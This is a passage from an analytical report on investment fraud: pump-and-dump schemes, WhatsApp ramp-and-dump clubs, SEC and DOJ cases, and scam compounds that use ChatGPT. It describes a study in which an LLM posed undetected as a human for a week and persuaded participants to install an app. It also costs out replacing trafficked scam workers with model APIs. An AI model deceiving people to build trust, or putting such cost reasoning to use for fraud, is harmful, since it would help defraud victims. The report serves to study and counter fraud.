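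Leuz and colleagues estimate that the average campaign cost German investors at least €1.45 million, assuming that customers of other online banks behaved similarly. The estimate excludes customers of traditional banks and victims in other countries. Some of the money went to sellers other than the operator. About 29% of the purchases made money. Eighteen percent of campaigns attracted none of the bank's customers, and the rest attracted a mean of 49 and a median of 13.

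Many of the buyers probably knew they were buying into a pump-and-dump. Day traders and other short-term traders were about 20% of those who took part and made 30% of the investments. They sold sooner and lost less than other investors, though they still lost on average. About 15% of participants bought into four or more campaigns. When BaFin published warnings about 21 of the campaigns, the number of investors buying fell by about 25%, but frequent traders hardly reacted.

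The less active investors look more like victims of deception. After their first pump-and-dump, they were 1.8 percentage points more likely than similar investors to leave the stock market.

### Telegram pumps

Members of many cryptocurrency pumps know that they are joining a pump, so the organiser doesn't need a false story. Xu and Livshits (2018), in *The Anatomy of a Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Scheme*, studied 412 pumps on the messaging app Telegram between June 2018 and February 2019. An organiser recruits members to a channel and announces the time and the exchange in advance, but names the coin only when the pump begins. Members rush to buy it, hoping to sell to someone slower. The organiser can buy the coin before naming it. Prices often moved in the hour before the coin was named, which suggests that many organisers did this.

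On 14 November 2018, at least four channels announced BVB, a dormant coin supposedly made for supporters of the football club Borussia Dortmund. Its price roughly tripled, peaked after 18 seconds, and was below its starting level within three and a half minutes. One channel didn't post the name until the price was at its peak, so members relying on it had practically no chance of making money. The largest channel had 12,333 members and the announcement received 1,376 views, but the whole event involved only 322 trades. Buyers spent about one bitcoin, roughly $6,000.

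Xu and Livshits estimate that organisers made $1.1 million from the 348 pumps with adequate price data, a return of 18%. The profits per pump below are their totals divided by the number of pumps, converted to dollars at $5,715, the average bitcoin price they used.

| Exchange | Trading in 30 days | Pumps | Organisers' return | Profit per pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | $21.7 billion | 51 | 15% | $16,700 |
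| Bittrex | $1.2 billion | 15 | 7% | $350 |
| Yobit | $0.8 billion | 102 | 52% | $310 |
| Cryptopia | $0.1 billion | 180 | 57% | $1,400 |
| All four | | 348 | 18% | $3,300 |

Organisers earned their highest percentage returns on the small exchanges, where a small amount of money could move prices a lot. They made most of their money on Binance, where they could sell much more. Their 15% return and $16,700 profit per pump on Binance imply a stake of about $111,000, compared with about $2,500 on Cryptopia. An organiser without that much capital couldn't have made the same profit just by recruiting on Binance.

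Xu and Livshits base their estimates on the rough assumptions that organisers bought at the price just before the pump and made all the sales on the way up. Organisers who bought earlier may have paid less and earned more, but fast members probably made some of the sales. The estimates also leave out the cost of recruiting members.

Promotion was still common on Telegram a few years later. In *Don't You Know, Pump it Up! Investigating Cryptocurrency Manipulation in Telegram-Driven Activity*, Moura, Paoletti and colleagues (2026) searched more than 20 million public messages from July 2021 to July 2022 for bursts of interest in a coin, then checked whether its price and trading moved at the same time. They found 47 likely pump-and-dumps, with a combined turnover of more than $200 million. The organisers' profits must have been much smaller than this turnover.

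### What was scarce if messages were not

Well before generative AI, then, an operator could send another message for almost nothing. Leuz and colleagues make the same point about stock promotion in general, noting that campaigns that once needed telemarketers, boiler rooms or the post could now use email lists and social media. *Cashtag piggybacking* (2018), a study of nine million tweets about US shares, found that coordinated groups of bots were already promoting low-value ones.

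Attention was harder to get, but it wasn't enough by itself. Most of the people who saw the BVB announcement evidently didn't trade, though they had joined a channel to do so. Across the Telegram pumps, announcements with more views tended to come with slightly smaller price rises. One coin rose 533% after an announcement with 18 views, while another rose less than 13% after an announcement with 325. View counts are a poor measure of participation, but the contrast also fits very thin markets, where a few buyers can move the price a lot.

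Touting also depended on belief, which was scarce and faded over time. Someone who received a spam email had to trust the story, or at least expect others to trust it. A Telegram member had to believe that someone else would buy at a higher price. Of the 315 Telegram channels that still existed when Xu and Livshits checked, 168 had been inactive for a month. Xu and Livshits suggest that members gave up after losing money a few times, so organisers abandoned the channel and recruited newcomers to another. Cheap messages could help organisers recruit, but experienced members would still remember their losses.

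To make the biggest profits, an operator also needed many cheap shares and accounts to sell them through. In the formula above, more buyers are worth little to an operator with few shares to sell. An LLM could have written WAMEX's press releases, but the scheme would still have needed the 6.9 million shares and the accounts at the Canadian brokerage.

If AI makes touting more profitable, it is therefore more likely to do so by making messages more persuasive than by increasing their number. In the invented example, getting readers to buy 20% more shares would raise the operator's profit from $50,000 to $60,000. Some evidence suggests that better writing could have such an effect. Leuz and colleagues scored the surviving tout messages from 0 to 3 for sophistication, based on features such as whether the text looked professional and cited financial data. Higher-scoring messages attracted more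 investors. This is only a correlation, and operators who wrote more carefully may also have had better mailing lists or promoted more plausible companies.

An LLM may add less by making promotion look natural. Moura and colleagues found that the language of pump-and-dump messages was indistinguishable from that of ordinary cryptocurrency discussion, and people wrote or automated those messages before ChatGPT came out. Operators now use private chat groups to promote small Nasdaq shares. One attraction of these groups is that operators can answer a doubtful reader's questions, which mass email did not allow.

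### Tests with AI-written posts

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether AI-written posts or AI-run accounts move prices in a live market or attract retail buyers. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) describes an experiment with a trading program that writes potentially misleading social media posts. To avoid accidentally committing securities fraud, the researchers used an offline imitation of a social network, where a language model wrote the other posts based on past share orders. No retail investors read the posts, so the experiment can't show whether any would have bought shares.

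The nearest evidence from real markets concerns bots in general. Moura and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tian and Xie that linked bot-driven hype on Twitter to short-term volatility in tokens newly sold through exchanges. Bots may have caused some of that volatility, but their operators may also have picked tokens that were already likely to be volatile, and bots can repeat slogans without an LLM. Bank records like those Leuz and colleagues used could show whether AI-written campaigns attract more buyers, if researchers could identify which campaigns used AI.

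## Fake investment clubs on WhatsApp and the ramping of small shares

A fake investment club requires the follow-up work that open touting avoided. Its operator talks to potential buyers in a private chat, often for weeks, before recommending the investment that will lose them their money. Some clubs promote a real but obscure share and others direct members to a fake trading platform, but the early steps look much the same to a member.

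### From the advert to the final tip

Clubs typically find members through Facebook or Instagram adverts that offer share tips or free lessons, often in the name of a well-known investor. Operators also send text messages or add people to a group chat, according to an *Investor Alert* from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers. The Canadian Securities Administrators' *Investor Alert* (2026) describes operators who first build a friendship or romance and then mention the club.

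In four clubs that the SEC (2025) has sued, a "professor" posted about the economy and the markets while an "assistant" dealt with members day to day. Other members posted screenshots of winning trades and praised the tips, but at least some of the screenshots appear to have come from people working for the operator. A newcomer could therefore see a busy group of successful investors without knowing how many were real.

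The first tips are often for a well-known, heavily traded share. If it rises, the members make a real profit at no cost to the operator. FINRA has also seen clubs give members a quick gain on a small share before recommending the one that the operator planned to dump.

A fake platform can produce the early win by itself. In August 2026 the SEC (2026) sued Ichcoin, a sham investment adviser whose operators ran a WhatsApp "business school". The operators told new members that each had received $500 to trade with, but this money and the profits existed only in the app. Members then wired their own money, and at least three had losses, one of about $1.9 million.

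Operators also use official paperwork to reassure members. Ichcoin had filed a form with the SEC using the industry identification number of an unrelated 87-year-old man in Georgia, and its website displayed a counterfeit SEC certificate. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Hong Kong Businessman Indicted for Role in Filing False SEC Investment Adviser* describes a similar but larger case. Prosecutors allege that the businessman and his associates filed false forms for at least ten shell companies, and that at least two of these then helped to sell shares through WhatsApp chats.

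After the early wins, the operator moves members to the investment from which the operator plans to profit. If this is a real share, members buy it through their own brokerage accounts, and FINRA says operators tell them which broker to use. If it is a fake platform, members send their money straight to the operator. In both cases the operator presses them to transfer savings from other accounts and to borrow. Members who report losses may be told they can win the money back by investing more.

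### How a ramp-and-dump differs from open touting

FINRA's *Avoiding Pump-and-Dump Scams* describes the promotion in a ramp-and-dump as slower and more deliberate than in an ordinary pump-and-dump. The operator also has much more control. Someone who sends a million emails about a share has little idea who will buy it, or when. A club operator tells members what to buy, how much, on which day and at what price, then asks them to confirm the trade, often with a screenshot. The operator can add up these purchases before starting to sell.

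An operator can also make more money by controlling when members sell. In the invented pump-and-dump example, readers bought a million shares and the operator made $50,000, provided that no reader sold first. If readers sell half their shares before the operator sells any, the price will already have fallen to 20 cents when the operator starts selling, and the operator will make only $25,000. Each share a reader sells early cancels out one that another reader bought. A touter can't do much about this, but a club operator who is still talking to the members can tell them to wait.

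The secrecy of a private chat probably helps the operator as well. In the pump-and-dumps that Leuz and colleagues studied, short-term traders sold sooner than other investors, and a private group can leave such traders out until the price has started to climb. FINRA notes that traders who follow rising prices may then buy without knowing about the scheme, which adds to demand without the operator having to message them.

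### The China Liberal Education case

China Liberal Education Holdings (Nasdaq: CLEU) was a Cayman Islands company that said it provided educational services in China. In March 2025 a grand jury in Chicago charged seven people from Malaysia and Taiwan with fraud over its shares. The indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Lim Xiang Jie Cedric* (2025), gives the following sequence of events. The totals are sums of the figures for each defendant.

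| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 December 2024 | CLEU closes at about 16 cents, below Nasdaq's $1 minimum |
| 24 December | The company merges every 15 shares into one, leaving about 29 million |
| 31 December | It issues about 240 million new shares but doesn't disclose them |
| 14–21 January 2025 | Six defendants deposit 47.8 million shares with two American brokers |
| 22–23 January | They sell 45.4 million shares for about $248 million |
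| 27 January | The company discloses the new shares; the price is about $7.30 |
| 29 January | The other defendant deposits and sells 7.3 million shares for about $56 million |
| 30 January | CLEU closes at about 14 cents |

While the defendants were depositing their shares, people in China posing as US-based investment advisers were messaging American investors. They recommended CLEU to investors who believed only 29 million shares existed. The seven defendants alone sold 52.7 million, nearly twice that number, for about $304 million. The share price, adjusted for the merger, was about $2.43 on 23 December and had roughly tripled by the time the company disclosed the new issue.

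In the formula for pump-and-dump profit, the chats supplied B, the shares that outsiders bought, and the undisclosed issue supplied S, the shares that the defendants could sell. The issue was at least as important as the chats. WAMEX, the most lucrative of the older pump-and-dumps described earlier, allegedly made $24 million from 6.9 million shares. The indictment doesn't say what the CLEU defendants paid for their shares, so the $304 million is their sales proceeds, not necessarily their profit.

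The company's disclosure didn't stop the buying at once, and two days later the last defendant still sold shares at an average of about $7.70. The filing showed that there were nine times as many shares as the company had previously reported, but club members were following instructions from people they took for professional advisers.

On 23 January, one of the brokers barred four of the defendants from selling more CLEU shares. Over the following days, prosecutors say, the four placed and immediately cancelled more than 2,500 orders to buy about 56 million shares, to make demand look stronger. In February the authorities seized about $215 million from the seven brokerage accounts, roughly 70% of the sales. One defendant had sold shares for $48 million but by then had only $73,000 left in the account. In the profit equation, the seizure would raise m, the share of takings that the operator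 fails to keep, to at least 0.7, compared with payment fees of 10–17% in the leaked call-centre accounts.

The indictment cites more than 600 American victims and others abroad. If those 600 had been the only buyers, they would have paid an average of about $500,000 each, so many other people must have bought the shares. In February 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice said investigators had identified thousands of victims. It opened a compensation fund with more than $200 million in forfeited assets. Nasdaq has delisted the share. When the department made its announcement, the defendants were not in custody and no court had tested the charges.

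Investors have also sued the company. Their *China Liberal Education Holdings complaint* (2026) alleges that the operators recruited victims through Facebook and Instagram adverts for clubs supposedly linked to celebrities and well-known investors, then added them to WhatsApp groups. It also alleges that CLEU's management had the company issue shares and warrants to the operators for use in the scheme. Neither allegation involves AI, and the indictment doesn't mention it.

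### Four clubs and three fake platforms

The SEC's complaint of 22 December 2025 concerns clubs that took members' money directly. It names four clubs and the three platforms they sent their members to.

| Club | Platform | Club's dates | Traced losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Wealth | Morocoin | January–June 2024 | $6.58 million |
| Lane Wealth | Morocoin | January–June 2024 | $3.06 million |
| AI Investment Education Foundation | Berge | July 2024–January 2025 | $0.68 million |
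| Zenith | Cirkor | July 2024–January 2025 | $3.72 million |

One person in Beijing paid to register three of the clubs, and money from all three platforms passed through the same bank account. Morocoin and Cirkor used the same slogans and published the same articles about cryptocurrency. Each platform showed live market prices and an account balance, but no trading took place.

Most of the losses came from two later steps. First, the clubs promoted new tokens as the equivalent of a company's first sale of shares. The companies behind the tokens, such as NeuralNet and HumanBlock, were invented, but they had websites, and HumanBlock also had a technical paper with a plan for building robots. Members could borrow from the platform to buy more tokens. The platform made these loans at no cost to itself by adding a number to the member's balance, but later demanded repayment in real money. One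 member paid about $116,000, added a supposed $800,000 loan and believed she had made more than $25 million.

The second step began when members tried to withdraw. The platforms told borrowers to repay their loans first, using money from outside their accounts. They also announced that the SEC was investigating and would freeze all accounts for about three years. They gave members ten days to withdraw their money and offered to speed this up for a fee. Some paid, but none received their money.

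The SEC traced $7.4 million in cryptocurrency from 57 investors and $6.6 million in ordinary money from 26. Some people may have paid in both ways, so the number of victims is between 57 and 83 and the average loss between $169,000 and $246,000. Even the lower figure is far above the averages in the leaked call-centre accounts. This doesn't show that clubs take more from a typical victim, because the SEC counted only American investors whose losses it had traced, while the call-centre averages cover every paying client.

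AI appears in the complaint mostly in claims that the SEC alleges were false. The professors and assistants said that their tips came from AI-generated "signals", and the SEC lists the existence of the AI software among the clubs' misleading statements. The Record's *SEC sues crypto firms defrauding investors* nevertheless reported that the companies filled the chats with AI-generated investment tips. A researcher counting AI-enabled frauds from news reports could easily record this as a case in which AI wrote the advice. The only actual use of AI that the SEC describes is in the advertising, which included some deepfake videos of prominent financial professionals.

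The case against the clubs and platforms appears still open, since Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Morocoin Tech Corp. et al* (2025) lists no judgment. In a separate case over false statements in a registration form, the SEC won a default judgment against AI Investment Education Foundation in April 2026, with a penalty of $1,182,254 (SEC, 2026). The company had given a Denver office address whose occupant had never heard of it.

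### What regulators have counted

American regulators noticed these clubs about a year after the release of ChatGPT. FINRA's *Investor Alert* (2024) reported nearly a dozen complaints since November 2023, with alleged losses in the millions. In July 2025, the FBI's *Fraudsters Target US Stock Investors through Investment Clubs Accessed on Social Media* (2025) reported at least 300% more complaints mentioning ramp-and-dumps than in 2024. The FBI didn't publish the number of complaints.

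Nasdaq's figures are more precise, although they cover all suspected manipulation, not just schemes run through chat groups. The exchange referred 10 matters to the SEC or FINRA in 2022, 8 in 2023, 52 in 2024 and 91 in 2025, and another 46 by the spring of 2026, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026). About 70% of the referrals between August 2022 and April 2025 concerned Chinese companies, which made up less than 10% of listings.

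AI could have contributed to this growth, but so could a larger supply of suitable shares. A record number of Chinese companies sought American listings in 2024, and many small listings have few shares in public hands. An operator who knew how to run a club would have had more shares to choose from, with or without an LLM. The FBI's warning may also have prompted more victims to complain, but only after the FBI had counted the 300% increase.

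The Financial Times estimated that investors lost $3.7 billion on a handful of Chinese shares in July 2025 alone, according to The Peak's *Billions vanish in pump and dump scams*. If that figure is based on the fall in the companies' market value, the operators may have received far less. CLEU's market value fell by about $1.9 billion between 27 and 30 January 2025, more than six times what the seven defendants got for their shares. Most of the lost value was on shares that nobody had bought at the inflated price.

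Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) was pursuing similar schemes before LLMs were widely available. In one case, it alleges that a syndicate ramped the shares of Wan Cheng between December 2020 and April 2021. A court has frozen up to HK$85.2 million (about $11 million) in assets, and the criminal trial of four defendants was due to begin in September 2026, according to Charltons' *Hong Kong SFC obtains court order to freeze up to HK$85.2 million*. In another case, reported by Caproasia, the SFC sought to freeze up to HK$219 million, its estimate of investors' losses.

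Mondo Visione's *Masterminds Jailed Up To 24 Months In Securities Fraud Case* (2026) describes a recent Hong Kong conviction involving two married couples who acted on information from "WeChat teachers". The men had their wives place orders to sell shares that the wives falsely claimed to own, according to Caproasia. Such sales make money if the price falls, so the couples seem to have been betting on the dump rather than running the groups. Two days after the sentencing, the SFC warned about ramp-and-dump schemes whose operators impersonate well-known stock commentators (Mondo Visione, *Hong Kong Securities And Futures Commission Cautions Against Ramp And Dump Schemes*, 2026). The Australian regulator ASIC (2026) has also described a spike in reports of WhatsApp share-tip groups that use fake endorsements.

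### Suspensions and new listing rules

In September 2025 the SEC set up a task force on cross-border fraud, including market manipulation. That month it also began suspending trading in small Asian companies whose shares strangers were promoting on social media. By late April 2026 it had suspended trading in 14 companies, and all of them remained halted, according to Cooley's *What Foreign Issuers Should Know About SEC Trading Suspensions* (2026). Each SEC suspension can last no more than ten business days, but the exchanges kept the halts in place afterwards. All 14 companies denied any part in the manipulation.

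These companies had raised only $5 million to $15 million when they listed, and 13 of them had sold their shares at $4. Some rose within days of listing. QMMM, a digital advertising company, traded between $1 and $4 for a year before jumping to $207 and then dropping to $71 within a week.

If the SEC suspends trading while the price is still rising, the operator may be left with shares that nobody can buy. After the crash, a suspension traps only the victims, because the operator already has the money. Cooley found examples of suspensions during both a rise and a fall.

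Nasdaq has also made it harder to list the kind of share these operators use. Since December 2025 it has been able to refuse a company whose shares look easy for outsiders to manipulate, even if the company has done nothing wrong. For companies that qualify for listing by their income, the minimum value of shares in public hands rose to $15 million in January 2026, as Gunderson Dettmer's *Nasdaq Expands Discretion to Deny Initial Listings for Third-Party Manipulation Risks* explains. Another rule, which took effect on 14 June 2026 according to Dunshee (2026), requires companies based in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau to raise at least $25 million when they first sell shares to the public.

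None of the 14 suspended companies had raised that much, but only six had their headquarters in mainland China or Hong Kong. One supporter of the rule told the SEC that fraudsters would move to other countries. Nasdaq replied that its power to refuse listings would cover such cases.

The rules for new listings also don't cover companies already on the exchange, like CLEU. In July 2026 the SEC approved a rule to remove companies whose market value stays below $5 million for 30 business days, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Approves Nasdaq’s New $5 Million MVLS Continued Listing Standard*. CLEU would have passed that test, since its market value was about $70 million before the ramp. Fewer suitable shares would reduce a ramp-and-dump operator's profit however little the chat cost, but would not affect a club that used a fake platform.

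### How much of the work AI does

An LLM could plausibly play the professor, the assistant and all the invented members of a club, but the official documents on these cases don't show one doing so. The FBI warns only that some members "may be bots or fake accounts". Neither requires an LLM, since a bot can post lines that somebody wrote in advance, and one person with several phones can run several accounts.

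A security firm that joins a club to study it can see the messages but not who or what wrote them. Fluent English, replies at any hour and near-identical posts could have come from an LLM, or from shift workers who paste from a script or write in their own language and use a translation tool. A firm's claim that a club is AI-run, if based only on the club's messages, is therefore weaker evidence than a worker's testimony or the operator's computer records.

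Some of the messages the SEC quotes are unpolished. The AI Wealth professor promised "a 0 risk advantage and 100% explosive profits!" on one token. An LLM could have produced smoother English, although awkward wording doesn't prove that a person wrote it. Members of that club lost at least $6.58 million despite the clumsy wording. Better translation might draw in people put off by such language, and it would help someone in China pose as an adviser in Chicago, but the operators could evidently reach wealthy Americans without perfect English.

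An LLM could also produce fake research quickly. The clubs needed websites for three invented companies and a technical paper for one of them. But an operator can show the same paper to every member of every club, so automating its production would save little per victim.

To estimate the work of running the chat, take a hypothetical club that has 20 real members and 80 fake ones, lasts 60 days, and pays its staff $10 an hour.

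| Role | Assumed work | Hours | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | one hour a day | 60 | $600 |
| Invented members | two messages each per day, one minute per message | 160 | $1,600 |
| Assistant | 15 minutes a day with each real member | 300 | $3,000 |
| Total | | 520 | $5,200 |

This comes to $260 per real member. The operator can lower the first two costs without AI by posting the same lectures and enthusiastic replies in ten groups at once. The assistant has a different conversation with each person, so the cost of the assistant grows with every real member. An LLM would therefore save the most by taking over the assistant's job.

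Cheaper labour would matter most to operators who target people with modest savings. At $169,000, the lowest possible average in the SEC's case, one victim's loss would cover the wages for 32 such clubs. At the Georgian call centre's average of $5,700, it would barely cover the wages for one, before the operator paid for adverts and laundering. If an LLM played the assistant and the invented members at negligible cost, wages would fall to $600 per club, and the same $5,700 could cover the wages for nine clubs.

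Invented members could also raise the conversion rate if a larger or more varied group made the club more convincing. The enforcement documents can't be used to measure this effect because they don't describe a comparable club without invented members.

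## Romance-baiting compounds and their use of language models

Until the victim is ready to invest, romance-baiting consists almost entirely of private conversations like those the assistant has with victims in a fake investment club. Many operators run these frauds from compounds in Southeast Asia, where workers follow scripts and type messages all day. An LLM is well suited to that work, but operators hold many of the workers by force, so the labour it would replace is already very cheap.

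### Who works in the compounds

The United Nations estimates that at least 300,000 people work in scam operations in Southeast Asia, according to The Next Web's *The scam economy is now bigger than Denmark’s GDP*. OHCHR's *A Wicked Problem* (2026) draws on interviews with victims of trafficking into these operations. The victims come from at least 66 countries (Mishra, 2026, *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia’s multi-billion-dollar scam centres*). Recruiters lured many of them abroad with offers of ordinary jobs, and their captors then beat them and forced them to commit fraud. However, INTERPOL cautions that not everyone committing fraud in a scam centre is a trafficking victim.

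Debt helps keep workers in the compounds. One of the insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed asked to stop scamming, and the company told him to repay what it had spent bringing him to Cambodia. Another insider's family paid $40,000 to get him out of Myanmar. Managers also overcharged workers for amenities, and one worker was billed for "breathing seaside air".

Some operators have left similar evidence in their ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that probably worked in or around Poipet, a Cambodian border city. Its members used ChatGPT to create adverts promising flights, meals, accommodation and visas for "chatter" jobs. They also kept records of employees' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some of their conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI couldn't establish the circumstances of any individual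 worker.

### How a compound divides the work

The 145 insiders in the Gressel study were 115 low-level scammers and 30 people in more senior roles, including team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers interviewed them and five victims between 2022 and 2025. They found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, and took notes instead of recording the interviews.

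Low-level workers both made the first contact and built trust. One worker described a company of about 100 people divided into teams of 12, with newcomers assigned to attracting "customers". Another played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, because most men wouldn't ask for details about it. Workers had scripts to copy, but they also received training in manipulation. One worker's training included a personality test.

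When a victim agreed to invest, a senior colleague took over. Such handovers came up in 127 of the 145 interviews. One worker didn't know how the company took the money, because she passed each account to another team once the relationship was stable.

The researchers pieced together the structure of one division in Myanmar, with about 300 staff, from insiders' accounts, floor plans sketched by trafficking victims, and staffing data confirmed by personnel managers. They found that 87% of the staff, about 260 people, made first contact with targets and built their trust. The other 13% handled management, technical work, laundering and the final extraction of money.

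The 87% is a share of staff in a single division, not of costs. Senior staff may cost far more per person, so replacing that 87% would probably save much less than 87% of the wage bill. In the leaked call centres, well-paid closers kept up the long relationships. In the compounds the lowest-ranking workers do this, which limits how much an operator can save by giving the job to software.

### What workers use ChatGPT for

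From late 2024, the researchers asked 34 insiders specifically about AI, and all 34 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Most copied text between ChatGPT and the chat with the victim. They used it to translate, make messages more fluent, change the tone, and draft replies based on the conversation so far. One worker who spoke no English preferred it to Google Translate because it could write in different emotional tones. Managers told staff to avoid Chinese models because they feared government surveillance.

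AI also helped with video calls, which had been difficult for men posing as women. One all-male team shared a laptop with face-swapping software so that several workers could use the same persona with different victims.

Fewer than 35% of the 34 insiders described more automated uses, such as generating varied opening messages and small trials in which one worker used an LLM to answer several victims at once. Gressel and colleagues received no reports of an LLM running the whole trust-building stage or an entire fraud. Senior staff still handled the final extraction of money because it required improvisation and a mistake could waste weeks of grooming.

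Ling Li, a co-author of the study, told Fortune (2025) that AI was already writing and sending the first messages in some centres. She worked on the interviews, so her account is not independent confirmation. The 34 insiders did not come from a random sample of compounds, and interviews with workers would tend to miss an operation that had replaced most of its workers with software.

OpenAI's account records offer independent evidence, and they match the interviews on the main tasks. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes banned networks that probably originated in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. They used ChatGPT mostly for simple tasks such as translation. In one Cambodian operation, scammers pasted in messages apparently received from targets and asked ChatGPT to continue the conversation as a fake investment expert. A centre in Myanmar also used it to organise work schedules, assign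 desks and dormitory places, and manage accounts.

Another operation, also probably Cambodian, ran fake investment clubs on WhatsApp. About half a dozen accounts appeared to be discussing investments, but the scammers had translated the entire discussion from Chinese in one block. This is direct evidence that some operators use an LLM to produce fake members' messages, though the translation saved very little labour in this case.

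OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a more automated case, a Cambodian network that posed as a dating agency and targeted young men in Indonesia. People generated some of its messages by prompting ChatGPT by hand, and an automated chatbot generated others. OpenAI called this combination unusual.

These reports provide little evidence of the total scale. OpenAI can see only its own service and reports selected cases. The network near Poipet may have contacted hundreds of targets, some of whom apparently lost thousands of dollars, but both figures come from the scammers' own messages. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million accounts banned in the second half of 2025, but that figure covers every kind of violation, so it can't be used to count scammers.

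### The week-long conversation trial

Gressel and colleagues tested whether an LLM could build trust without a human worker. They recruited volunteers for what they described as a study of online relationships; 32 people started and 22 finished. Each participant had two WhatsApp partners for seven days, one human and one LLM, and had to chat with each for at least 15 minutes a day. Participants didn't know that one partner was an AI.

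Both partners followed a week-long plan based on scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversations platonic. The LLM partner ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with software that delayed its replies, kept summaries of earlier days and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. On the fourth day it pretended to be ill. On the seventh day each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

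Participants rated the LLM partner higher on overall trust (p = 0.007). If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would appear about seven times in 1,000. The LLM also scored significantly higher on emotional trust and felt connection. It scored higher on reliability and online trust too, but those differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.076 and 0.085). Participants sent it 70–80% of their messages, and one called its companionship "almost addictive".

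The LLM persuaded ten of the 22 participants (46%) to install its app, and the human partners persuaded four (18%). Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant but give no p-value. Each participant received both requests, so the strength of the result depends on how many installed both apps. The table shows an exact test for each possible overlap.

| Installed both apps | Only the LLM's | Only the human's | Probability of a split at least this uneven by chance |
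|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 3% |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 7% |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 11% |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 15% |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 18% |

The difference passes the usual 5% threshold only if all four people who installed the human partner's app also installed the LLM's.

The two requests also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle game, and the LLM recommended a productivity app for tracking habits. The LLM had also prepared participants for its request two days earlier by saying that it was helping a friend improve the app. Some participants may have found a habit tracker more useful than a game, or the LLM's story more convincing.

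The human partners came from the lead author's university and had six hours of training, whereas a compound worker might have months of practice. Gressel and colleagues therefore think that real scammers would have done better. This may be true of the most skilled workers, but a forced worker handling many chats at once could be less attentive than someone with time set aside for the study. It is therefore uncertain how the LLM would compare with a typical compound worker.

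All the partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, which gave participants good reason to think the app was safe. This probably raised both installation rates, so neither is a reliable estimate of the share of strangers who would comply. Participants also had to chat for 15 minutes a day, so the partners did not face one of a scammer's main problems, getting someone to keep replying. Even so, 10 of the 32 people who started the trial dropped out, which Gressel and colleagues attributed to lack of time or interest.

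After learning that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since even those who had briefly been suspicious had nearly all decided they were talking to a person. This explanation is plausible, but they asked participants to identify the AI only after revealing that there was one. For a fraud, identifying the AI afterwards also matters less than whether people believed the persona during the conversation.

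The trial is reasonable evidence that an LLM available in early 2025 could be at least as engaging as a lightly trained person over a week of friendly chat. It is much weaker evidence that the LLM would have taken more money than the person, since nobody asked participants to pay anything.

### Comparing a worker with a model

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying to use a model through an API, which lets software send it requests. A rough calculation can test whether this is still true. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word.

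| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Length of the conversation | 30 days |
| Replies the scammer sends | 40 a day, or 1,200 in total |
| Text the model reads for each reply | 5,000 tokens |
| Text the model writes for each reply | 100 tokens |
| Conversations one worker handles at a time | 20 |
| Full cost of a worker | $300 a month |

The number of replies is based on the 30 to 50 turns a day in the test conversations that Gressel and colleagues wrote to imitate romance-baiting. The other values are invented. The model processes far more text than it produces because each reply requires the persona, a summary of earlier days and the recent messages. The 5,000 tokens also allow for extra steps, such as checking whether to restart a quiet conversation.

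Gressel and colleagues say that workers manage dozens of conversations at once. If each conversation takes 40 replies a day, 20 conversations would require a message every 72 seconds for 16 hours, so the larger numbers probably include many people who rarely reply. The $300 is meant to cover food, a bed, guards, recruitment and any pay.

A month-long conversation would use 6 million input tokens and 120,000 output tokens. The table gives the cost at three prices, ignoring discounts for text the model has recently processed.

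| Price per million tokens, read / written | One conversation | 20 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| $3 / $15 | $19.80 | $396 |
| $1 / $5 | $6.60 | $132 |
| $0.30 / $1.50 | $1.98 | $40 |
| One worker | $15 | $300 |

The highest price is the list price of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the main model in the trial. The middle price is the launch price of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model released in October 2025 and still in use in 2026. The lowest price is hypothetical. Squire's much shorter marketplace conversations cost about 1.5 cents each, including the cost of simulating the buyer.

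On these assumptions, the insiders were right about the more expensive model, which costs about a third more than the worker. But their claim no longer holds for a small model like Haiku, if it can do the job well enough. To be cheaper than Haiku, a worker would have to cost less than $132 a month, or about $4.40 a day, including everything from meals to a share of the bribes.

The result depends on how much text the model reads. If Haiku read 20,000 tokens per reply instead of 5,000, it would cost $492 for 20 conversations, and the worker would again be cheaper. Discounts for repeated text would lower the model's cost, since most of what it reads is the same each time.

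An operator who already holds workers may also ignore the money already spent on trafficking them and consider only the cost of keeping them. Some workers bring in money through ransoms. The $40,000 ransom from one worker's family would cover more than 11 years of costs at $300 a month.

Giving workers ChatGPT is much easier than replacing them. If a subscription costs $20 a month, it pays for itself once a worker can handle 22 conversations instead of 20. The operator needs no programmers and can keep the same scripts and supervisors. This may explain why all 34 insiders used ChatGPT while far fewer described automation.

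Full automation would also save less than the headcount suggests. If the Myanmar division replaced its 260 or so junior workers with Haiku, it would save $168 per worker each month, or about $44,000 in total. In the invented fraud, each paying victim is worth $7,000 after laundering, so just over six extra victims a month would bring in as much. The division would have about 5,200 conversations a month and, at a conversion rate of 2%, 104 paying victims. A model that raised conversion by 6%, from 2% to 2.12%, would therefore be worth about as much as one that replaced the junior workers without changing the conversion rate.

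Even a modest gain in victims' trust would be worth far more than the saving on labour if it increased payments. Using the model would cancel that saving if it lost the compound one victim in 16.

### A dating network that automated its conversations

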